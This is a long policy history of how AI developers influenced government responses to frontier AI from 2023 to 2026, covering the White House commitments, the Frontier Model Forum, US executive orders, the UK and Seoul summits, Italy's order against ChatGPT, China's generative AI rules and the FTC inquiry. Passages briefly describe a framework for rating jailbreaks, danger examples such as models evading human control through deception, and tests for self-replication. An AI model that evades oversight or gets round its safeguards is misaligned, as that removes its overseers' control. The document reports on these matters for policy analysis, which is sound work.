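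One weakness in this defence is that the government already had the legal power it used in October. The October order required developers to give the government the results of safety tests, and it relied on the Defense Production Act, an old emergency law. Officials could in principle have used that law in July, although an order of that length takes time to write, and Buchanan said the administration built the order on the pledges. He also said that the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, published on the same day as the order, was "built heavily upon" them. Text that American companies had agreed to thus became the basis of an international agreement within about three months. This is some of the clearest evidence of the companies' influence on policy abroad, even if American and Japanese officials brought the text to the G7.

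Critics feared that the pledges would protect large companies. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that established firms like such agreements because they can shape the rules while "the newcomers don't have a say". The July text put little burden on newcomers, who did not have to sign and whose models mostly fell outside the scope clause. The bigger advantage for the signatories was political. According to The New York Times, the commitments let them show they were acting responsibly and helped them forestall or shape legislation. In the text, the companies say they intend to keep the pledges until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, which at least implies that laws will follow.

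The White House could reach an agreement in eleven weeks partly because the leading models were built by a handful of companies, all of them American and all wanting to look cooperative that summer. Planners could not count on voluntary commitments after a breakthrough by a company that refused to take part.

The pledges proved durable. A later administration rescinded the October order, which required developers to report test results, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

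## The Frontier Model Forum and the spread of the term "frontier"

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they had promised the White House to set up or join a body of this kind. Four competitors could hardly have agreed on a new organisation in five days, so they were presumably already planning the Forum when they made the promise, which may not have changed their plans much. Rivals who share information risk breaking antitrust law, and Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease the companies' concern about this.

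The founding statement, which Anthropic (2023) published on behalf of the four companies, lists the Forum's aims as advancing research on AI safety, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge about risks with governments and others, and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. A company could join if it developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety, and was willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

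The founders defined a frontier model as a large, versatile one whose abilities go beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models". Like the scope clause in the White House commitments, this wording points to the next model rather than the products on sale. The founders obviously didn't mean it literally, since that would have kept every company out: any model a company has already deployed is an existing model.

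### Members, money and output

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in its *Publications*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. At least four of them work on policy or public affairs. In 2023 the founders had also promised an advisory board with diverse backgrounds and perspectives, but the annual report doesn't mention one. It also omits the fourth aim, on climate change and cancer, and says the Forum concentrates on serious risks to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

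The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research grant programme paid for by the four founders and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built a test of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The Meridian Institute managed the fund at first, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, an industry body, now chooses which outside researchers receive the money, including some who design tests for its members' models.

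By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, mostly on how to test models and limit dangerous uses. A brief from March 2025 divides information from biological safety tests into three tiers: what developers should publish, what only trusted experts should see, and what should stay private. That month the members also signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. The founders had promised the White House 20 months earlier, in July 2023, to work towards such sharing.

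The Forum's latest project is about jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains how to rate jailbreaks that could help hackers. An assessor scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The combined scores place the jailbreak in a tier, so that companies can fix the worst ones first. The Forum is taking public comments on the framework until 21 December 2026. The Forum also testified at a House hearing on AI security in June 2026 and has sent the US government five written comments since 2024.

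### The paper that proposed frontier regulation

Twenty days before the Forum's launch, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for what it called "frontier AI" models. Three of its six lead authors worked for AI companies, two at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. The other 18 authors included academics, think-tank researchers, two lawyers, and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A note says that the authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim. OpenAI also published the paper on its website.

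By June 2026 the economist Anton Korinek, one of the lead authors, had left academia to work for an AI company, according to Hashim in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their four examples were letting a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control. They thought that existing models did not yet appear to be this dangerous, but that regulators should assume the next generation could be.

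They argued that ordinary regulation, which focuses on risky uses, would miss part of the problem for three reasons. Developers may not know what a model can do until after they release it. Safeguards can fail once many people try to get around them. And a model can spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release, beyond any regulator's reach.

At a minimum, developers would assess models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, base release decisions on the risks they found, and watch for new risks after release. Governments would require companies to register and report their work, and would enforce safety standards, perhaps through licences. The paper said that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

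The White House commitments contain the first two practices, and the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses covers part of the fourth. They leave out the third, since no signatory had to hold back a model that did badly in testing, and they include no enforcement. The paper probably did not cause the overlap, because the administration's talks with the companies had begun two months before the paper was published, and OpenAI was already using outside testers. Both texts probably drew on OpenAI's practices and staff.

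The commitments also define their scope differently, by comparing a new model with the best existing ones. Some of the paper's authors preferred this kind of definition because a regulator can apply it without first working out whether a model is dangerous. Its weakness is that a model stops counting as frontier when a better one appears, even though it is no safer than before.

### The executive order and 10²⁶ operations

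President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 returned to a definition based on danger. The order, published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2023), calls the models it covers "dual-use foundation models". It gives three examples of what could make them dangerous. All three resemble examples in the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and the only example from the paper that the order leaves out is disinformation. The paper's phrase about evading human control, "through means of deception and obfuscation", appears in the order as "through means of deception or obfuscation".

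That phrase is so distinctive that coincidence is unlikely. Whoever drafted the order may have read the paper, or both texts may have drawn on an earlier one. Some of the resemblance certainly comes from shared sources. Both the order and the paper describe these models as "trained on broad data", which the paper quoted from a well-known definition of foundation models by researchers at Stanford.

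The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming. The Commerce Department was to decide which models the duty covered and to update the rule regularly. Until then, the duty applied to any model whose training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required the owners of very large computing clusters to report them. A cluster just big enough to qualify, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

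In an appendix to the paper, Anderljung and colleagues suggested the same number, 10²⁶ operations, as an example of a threshold, and considered exempting every model below it. They liked that such a rule would be simple and that a developer could tell before training whether it would apply. They also saw that it would weaken with time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power. They made no definite recommendation.

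The matching number is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The paper set the number at 10²⁶ operations because that was probably more than anyone had used to train a model by then, and anyone else looking for a round number just above the existing models could have chosen it independently. But the White House did not have to set its threshold above the existing models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its most tightly regulated class at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. By choosing the higher number, the White House probably left out every model already on the market, as the July commitments had.

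There is better evidence linking the order to the commitments. Buchanan said the administration built the order on them, and one detail supports this. Until official testing guidance was ready, companies had to report any red-teaming for "self-replication or propagation". The paper's four examples don't include a model's ability to copy itself, but the commitments do. Altman had also suggested, at the Senate hearing in May, that models be tested for it. He didn't invent the test, but it is one of the few specific ideas that a reader can trace from a developer's public testimony through the commitments to a binding rule.

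### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain chose "frontier" AI as the subject of its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It states that this definition builds on those used by "various civil society and corporate actors", but names none. The Forum's definition is the closest known candidate. Both refer to "a wide variety of tasks" and compare models with the most advanced ones.

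Adding "match" to the definition brought in products the companies were already selling. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples. Britain could easily include these models because the summit papers imposed no duties.

Even officials were inconsistent about whether frontier AI already existed. The Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) adopts the official definition and says that the large models of the time meet it. A few pages later, it lists the improvements that future systems will need to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", including better memory and more autonomy.

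Companies also contributed to the summit under their own names. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six that published their policies beforehand: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These six later made up the Forum. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the UK government described as an "initial mutual understanding of frontier AI".

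Companies made firmer promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, signed the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text defines frontier AI almost word for word as the British did. One paragraph lists eight "best practices" that match the eight White House pledges in the same order, from red-teaming to using AI for the world's greatest challenges.

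The Seoul text then goes further than the White House commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. This resembles the paper's third practice, which the July commitments had left out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies that had published such policies.

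The table separates links that an official or a document confirms from those that rest only on similar wording.

| Text | Which models it covers | Documented link | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, 6 July 2023 | Models that could have severely dangerous capabilities; 10²⁶ operations as an example | Company staff were among the authors | – |
| White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | Models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" | The companies negotiated and signed them | An alternative definition in the paper; two of its safety practices |
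| Forum's founding statement, 26 July 2023 | Models that "exceed" the most advanced existing ones | Four signatories of the commitments wrote it | The scope clause of the commitments |
| US executive order, 30 October 2023 | Models that could have severely dangerous capabilities; 10²⁶ operations until Commerce set a rule | The commitments, according to Buchanan | The paper's examples of danger and its threshold |
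| UK summit papers, October 2023 | Models that "match or exceed" today's most advanced ones | Unnamed civil society and corporate definitions | The Forum's definition |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones | The Bletchley agreements, according to the UK government | The eight White House pledges, in order |

The texts in the last row list the same eight promises in the same order, which is almost as strong evidence of a connection as a statement acknowledging one would be. The other similarities are weaker evidence, and none of them shows whether a company or an official suggested the words.

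### Whether the Forum held off regulation

On the day of the launch, Confino (2023) raised the possibility in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the Forum would have undue influence on future rules. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist. Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the voluntary commitments, which the Forum was meant to help carry out, would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. Governments may see less need to write standards if companies are already organising their own.

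Some of the record fits this suspicion. The founding statement calls for "appropriate guardrails" but not for a law, whereas employees of some of the same companies had written in the July paper that governments would have to intervene. The measures that later texts took from the paper, or at least shared with it, were mostly ones that companies could carry out themselves. Testing and outside scrutiny appear in both sets of commitments. Compulsory reporting appears only in the executive order, and none of the later texts in the table includes a licensing requirement.

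But if the companies meant the Forum to prevent binding rules, it did not work for long. The US government imposed reporting duties three months later, and the EU later passed the AI Act. Congress passed no comparable law, but it is generally slow to legislate, which is enough to explain why.

A related criticism is that talk of the frontier shifts attention from harms that AI already causes to dangers that future models might bring. Deborah Raji had objected to this emphasis in Washington. The Bletchley agenda supports the criticism, because it concentrated on misuse, such as biological attacks, and on loss of control over AI. The British government left misinformation, discrimination and job losses to other forums, saying it did not want to duplicate their work. In the United States the two concerns competed less. Biden's order covered privacy and the government's own use of AI as well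 as the most powerful models. Anderljung and colleagues also wrote that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention.

Defenders of the companies' role reply that only developers knew enough to write useful standards. Fagan accepted much of this. He said that outsiders can't know exactly how a company built an algorithm or what data it used, and that "regulators will always be behind". The Government Office for Science likewise expected people without access to unreleased models to have trouble following what those models could do. But it warned that companies' need to attract investment and users was highly likely to influence what their executives said about AI.

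The reply is convincing for some of the Forum's work. Six companies that see attacks on their own models every day are well placed to decide which jailbreaks are worst. The reply is much less convincing on which models a rule should cover. Outsiders had estimated the computing power behind existing models, and whether to set a threshold above or below them is a political choice that doesn't require access to trade secrets. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that rules based on private-sector expertise could favour industry, and advised governments to get detailed input from academia and civil society before adopting any of their proposals. Fagan held policymakers, not the companies, responsible for preventing undue influence.

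### The end of the executive order

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, ending the duty to report models above 10²⁶ operations after about a year. The Republican Party had promised to revoke the order in its 2024 platform, so party politics is enough to explain the decision, without any influence from the companies. Three days later, Trump signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI (Federal Register, 2025).

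The term "frontier" stayed in use after the order ended. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on "covered frontier models", with the threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that a model qualifies because of its abilities in cyberattack and defence, as measured by classified tests. The following month a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a "Frontier Act". According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*, the bill would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

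## Government responses in 2023 that the developers did not write

The US executive order, the British summit and the Seoul commitments all used ideas or wording that AI companies had published or agreed to. Other responses to ChatGPT began without the companies. Italy's privacy regulator acted against the chatbot on its own initiative, China wrote rules for a kind of product that OpenAI did not offer there, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, demanded documents from OpenAI. These cases, and the programmes that governments had begun before ChatGPT came out, complicate the claim that the developers co-wrote the government response of 2023.

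### Programmes older than ChatGPT

Some governments had made AI regulation a priority long before November 2022, as *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) points out. The main programmes in Brussels, Washington and Beijing were:

- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 31 December 2021: China signs rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news and shopping apps.
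- March and August 2022: NIST, the US standards agency, publishes two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress had ordered.
- 4 October 2022: The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five non-binding principles on matters such as discrimination and data privacy.
- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.
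- 25 November 2022: China signs rules on "deep synthesis", its term for what most people now call generative AI.

Because of these programmes, simply comparing policy before and after ChatGPT's release can be misleading. ChatGPT did not cause China's deep synthesis rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023, or the framework that NIST finished on 26 January, even though both came within two months of its release.

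China already had rules for much of what ChatGPT does five days before its release. They are particularly easy to mistake for a reaction to ChatGPT because they cover generated text as well as images, video and sound. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, attributes them to face-swap videos that had caught the public's attention and to the Communist Party's long-standing concern about what people read and watch online. The rules require watermarks on generated content and security assessments for some services.

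Policies that predate ChatGPT can still reflect company influence. OpenAI had lobbied on the AI Act in 2022. Sheehan found that Chinese technology companies had nudged regulators from the ominous word "deepfakes" to the blander "deep synthesis". NIST invited companies to comment on its drafts. The export controls are the best example of a policy that the affected industry did not want, since American chip makers lost customers in China because of them.

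### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that users might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading press reports. Its president signed an urgent order against OpenAI on 30 March, and the authority announced it the next day. This account comes from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended the investigation.

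The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, based its order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the Garante found that OpenAI did not properly inform people whose data it collected and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. The Garante also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which breaks the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using the service, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

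The order was only two pages long, as the law firm Clifford Chance (2023) noted, but it took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The Garante stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy but did not ban ChatGPT itself. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

None of the four findings concerns the model's capabilities. GPT-4 had come out sixteen days before the order, but the same complaints would have applied on the day ChatGPT was released. Liguori and Foco mention months of heavy media coverage as well as the data breach. ChatGPT's popularity therefore probably helped prompt the investigation, but the breach better explains why the Garante acted that week.

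No known evidence shows that OpenAI influenced the order itself, but the company did help shape what followed. On 3 April it emailed the Garante to offer a meeting, and on 5 April its top managers spoke to the authority's board by video. It then sent two letters offering to cooperate and asking the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The table groups these conditions by subject.

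| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training, and show users this notice before they register | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
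| Let people object to the use of their data, even if they don't use ChatGPT | 30 April | Put forms online |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by email or form, and said it was still researching correction |
| Ask users in Italy their age and keep out minors | 30 April | Kept out under-13s, but admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had consented |
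| Submit a plan for verifying ages, to begin by 30 September | 31 May | Suggested several methods, and in September chose an outside company, Yoti |
| Run an information campaign in all the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and gave an interview without the Garante's agreement |

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. In a statement that day, quoted by ANSA (2023), the Garante noted that OpenAI had made some of the new information available outside Europe too. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it was "excited to welcome" its Italian users back.

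The conditions gave OpenAI some flexibility. The Garante let the company choose between consent and legitimate interest as its legal basis for using people's data, though it kept the power to review that choice later. Consent would have been far harder for OpenAI to get. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on legitimate interest does not have to ask people's permission first, if its reasons for using their data outweigh their rights. OpenAI also seems to have softened the condition on age. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the press release on the conditions, said that new users in Italy would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI let younger teenagers use ChatGPT, and the Garante still allowed the service to return. This was a small concession, since the Garante's own plan for later age checks accepted parental consent.

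Relations between the Garante and OpenAI worsened after April. The Garante objected strongly to the information campaign, which OpenAI had designed without it, and refused to let the company use its logo. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches of the GDPR and ordered a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. A Rome court annulled that decision in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland, because Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, and it did not annul the 2023 order.

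Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) adds that regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations in 2023. By March 2026 none had published a final decision on the months around ChatGPT's launch. The essay nevertheless credits European regulators with real changes to ChatGPT, and argues that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. That argument may be a little too strong, because OpenAI had drafted an assessment of ChatGPT's effects on privacy in February, before the bug. But the company had not published the notices and forms in the four months between the launch and the order, and it published them less than a month after the order.

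### China's draft and final rules

OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but ChatGPT logins were soon on sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2023, Chinese authorities had told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April, the day the Garante set its conditions. The draft came 132 days after ChatGPT's release, according to *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026).

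The CAC could move so quickly partly because it had just written two similar sets of rules. It took comments on the draft until 10 May and published the final version on 13 July, to take effect on 15 August. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, compares the two versions in detail and shows that the final one was much softer.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
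|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services for "the public", without saying who that is | Organisations that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it to the public are exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that data is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve the data |
| Illegal output | Prevent the model from producing it again within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
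| Security assessment | All covered services | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling users from what they type | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Penalties in the rules themselves | Suspension or closure, and fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |
| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other agencies |

Few people had expected a major overhaul of the draft. Brussee reviewed an April forum in which ten experts discussed it, and found that none had explicitly raised the possibility. Researchers regarded the CAC as powerful and concerned above all with security, and thought Chinese regulators rarely changed a draft much after publishing it.

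The final rules still controlled what chatbots could produce by requiring providers to uphold "core socialist values", and the CAC could have foreign services blocked if they did not comply. Scholars disagree about how lenient the other rules were. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) emphasises that China dropped its plan to require advance approval for every service. Zhang points out that services able to shape public opinion still had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Zhang calls this a licensing requirement, and the only one in the world at the time.

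The two descriptions are compatible, and for a popular chatbot the difference between the draft and the final rules was probably small. Sun and Zeng report that by 4 September eleven companies had completed the filing and received approval to offer their services to the public. The exemption mattered more to a hospital or factory that used AI internally. *Securing the Future of GenAI* describes the exemption as the most significant change to the draft.

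China thus had something like a licence for AI two months after Altman asked the US Senate for one. Altman wanted licences for dangerous future models, whereas China's requirement applied to ordinary chatbots before their launch and served mainly to control public opinion. The resemblance is not evidence that OpenAI influenced the Chinese rules, especially as the CAC had published the stricter version a month before Altman testified.

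### Whether Chinese companies softened the rules

Chinese companies are a more plausible influence. According to Sun and Zeng, several of the changes appear to be due to feedback from industry and legal experts. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes linked to the industry ministry. The companies had an obvious interest in the changes, because the draft's rule on training data would have been almost impossible to obey. Nobody who trains a model on internet text can guarantee that all of it is accurate.

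As with OpenAI in Brussels, the changes match what companies wanted, but others wanted them too. Researchers have also had to rely partly on public statements by companies and lawyers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023) used such statements to infer what their formal comments probably contained.

Zhang attributes the leniency mostly to the state's own interests. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its own projects. The economy had been in a slump since early 2023, and officials wanted to restore business confidence. American chip restrictions also made them more reluctant to hold back Chinese developers. If Zhang is right, the US export controls of October 2022 helped soften China's response to ChatGPT.

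Brussee reaches a similar conclusion from a broader comparison of draft and final CAC documents, using language-processing software to measure the changes. Brussee finds that bureaucratic complexity and officials' own preferences shaped the effect of public comments more than outside pressure did. In Brussee's account, consultation brings out existing disagreements within the state, in this case between security and economic development.

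The list of agencies behind the final rules supports this. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the final version also came from the industry and science ministries and the national planning agency, which are responsible for promoting AI. The CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, only thirteen days after comments closed. That was enough time to revise particular clauses in response to companies, but rather little to rethink the whole approach unless other parts of the government were already pushing for it.

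Chinese companies therefore probably had an influence similar to industry's in Brussels. They probably improved individual clauses, and they may have helped the economic ministries win an argument with the CAC. Nothing suggests that they chose the subject of the rules or proposed the registration requirement. That requirement dates from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the CAC began work on because news apps were weakening the party's control over what people read.

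### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI became public on 13 July 2023, the day China published its final rules. The Washington Post had obtained the agency's demand for information, about 20 pages long. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in "unfair or deceptive" practices, which American consumer law forbids. It asked how OpenAI handled personal data, including about the bug of 20 March, and about false and damaging statements ChatGPT had generated about real people. It also asked how OpenAI trained its models and tested them before release.

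A company has to answer such a demand, and the FTC can go to court if the company refuses. But the demand did not require OpenAI to change ChatGPT, so it had much less immediate effect than the Italian order.

OpenAI, the target of this inquiry, had no reason to want it. An advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had filed a complaint about the company with the FTC in March. Altman tweeted that it was disappointing to see the request start with a leak, but that OpenAI would work with the agency. Eight days later, OpenAI joined six other companies at the White House to announce the voluntary commitments. Its good relations with Biden's staff and many members of Congress evidently did not protect it from an independent agency enforcing an existing law.

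### How these responses differ from the others

The table lists the three cases alongside responses that the developers helped to shape. It shows the number of days from ChatGPT's release until each response became official or, in the FTC's case, public.

| Response | Days | Legal force | Main subject | Companies' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | 120 | Binding at once | Privacy and children | None known before the order; OpenAI then negotiated |
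| China's rules | 132 (draft), 225 (final) | Final version binding from 15 August | Content and public opinion | Chinese companies responded to the draft |
| FTC inquiry | 225 | Compulsory demand for information | Harm to consumers | OpenAI was the target |
| White House commitments | 233 | None | Mostly future models | Companies negotiated and signed them |
| US executive order | 334 | Binding duty to report | Danger from future models, among other subjects | Built on the commitments, according to Buchanan |
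| Bletchley declaration | 336 | None | Danger from the most capable models | Companies published safety policies for the summit |

Italy, China and the FTC all dealt with the kind of product that people were already using and with fairly ordinary harms, such as leaked data or false statements about someone. The responses that the developers helped to shape differed most clearly in paying more attention to what later models might do.

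The Italian order and the Chinese draft came well before the White House commitments, but the FTC's inquiry became public, through a news report, only eight days before them. The FTC had sent its demand before that report, though probably not long before.

Existing law, as well as the companies' absence, may also explain the early action. The Garante and the FTC had laws they could enforce, and the CAC had rules it could adapt. None of them needed a developer's help to understand a problem like a data breach. Officials who worried about biological weapons or loss of control had no comparable law and little experience with the subject, so they had more reason to ask the companies for help and to begin with promises. If OpenAI had stayed away from Washington, the White House might still have needed until July to produce anything, and the result might have been just as weak.

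Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially because the legal systems differ so much. The Garante's president could sign an urgent order alone, and the CAC could write binding rules without waiting for a legislature. Biden could not impose most of what he wanted from the companies without legislation.

In Italy and China, companies also joined the process after the governments' first move, so the final results were not free of their influence. But they had much less bargaining power there than in Washington. Any of the seven companies could have refused to sign the White House commitments, whereas OpenAI had to satisfy the Garante before it could reopen ChatGPT in Italy.

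## Who wrote the 2026 rules on reviewing models before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws that hackers could exploit. It first gave the model only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic warned of the danger while hardly anyone could use its model, whereas OpenAI had released ChatGPT to everyone at once and expected little from it. The US government's response to Mythos is a rough test of whether the pattern of 2023 repeats.

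Officials involved the companies almost immediately. In late April they briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order would have set up a working group of officials and technology executives to design a way to vet new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. In early May the Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

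### An order signed at the second attempt

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with company executives beside him, but called off the signing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full draft. The draft proposed a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

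Gizmodo reports two explanations from Politico. One is that the heads of the top AI companies could not come and meant to send deputies. The other is that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. The second explanation fits better with what Trump told reporters, which was that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He was also under pressure to sign, since Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to him in favour of the order.

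Trump signed the executive order on 2 June without ceremony, PBS reported. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable changes. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary joined the officials whom the framework's drafters had to consult. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, so they got most of the cut they sought. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called the 30 days a compromise and quoted Google's Kent Walker, who welcomed the order as an "important step forward".

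The shorter period is the best evidence that the industry changed the order, because the complaint, the cancelled signing and the cut followed one another within two weeks. It is still not known who proposed 30 days. Officials had another draft by 24 May, according to an index of government records described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), but they have refused to release it.

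The voluntary status of the scheme is weaker evidence. The draft that Trump rejected already said that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing, so Sacks did not win that clause just before the signing. Companies may have asked for it in April, but the government also had a legal reason to include it. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that the order does not rely on one.

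The order openly gave companies a role in the next stage by telling agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also gives the government more time than most press reports suggest. It counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, not to the public, so officials could have a model considerably more than 30 days before the public does.

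OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on the day Trump signed the order, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive that no company had publicly asked for. It barred Anthropic from sharing its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with foreign nationals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that is suing for records on the government's AI reviews. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, presumably because it had no quick way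 to tell which of its users were foreign.

Export controls normally keep goods and technical knowledge out of other countries. The government had used them in 2022 to restrict China's supply of chips, but never before to control access to a model. Export controls let officials control that access immediately, although the new order said they were not doing so.

The action does seem to have started with a developer, though not the one it harmed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes it to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak. Amazon also builds models and, like Anthropic, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. But reporting a weakness to the government doesn't mean Amazon asked it to withdraw the product.

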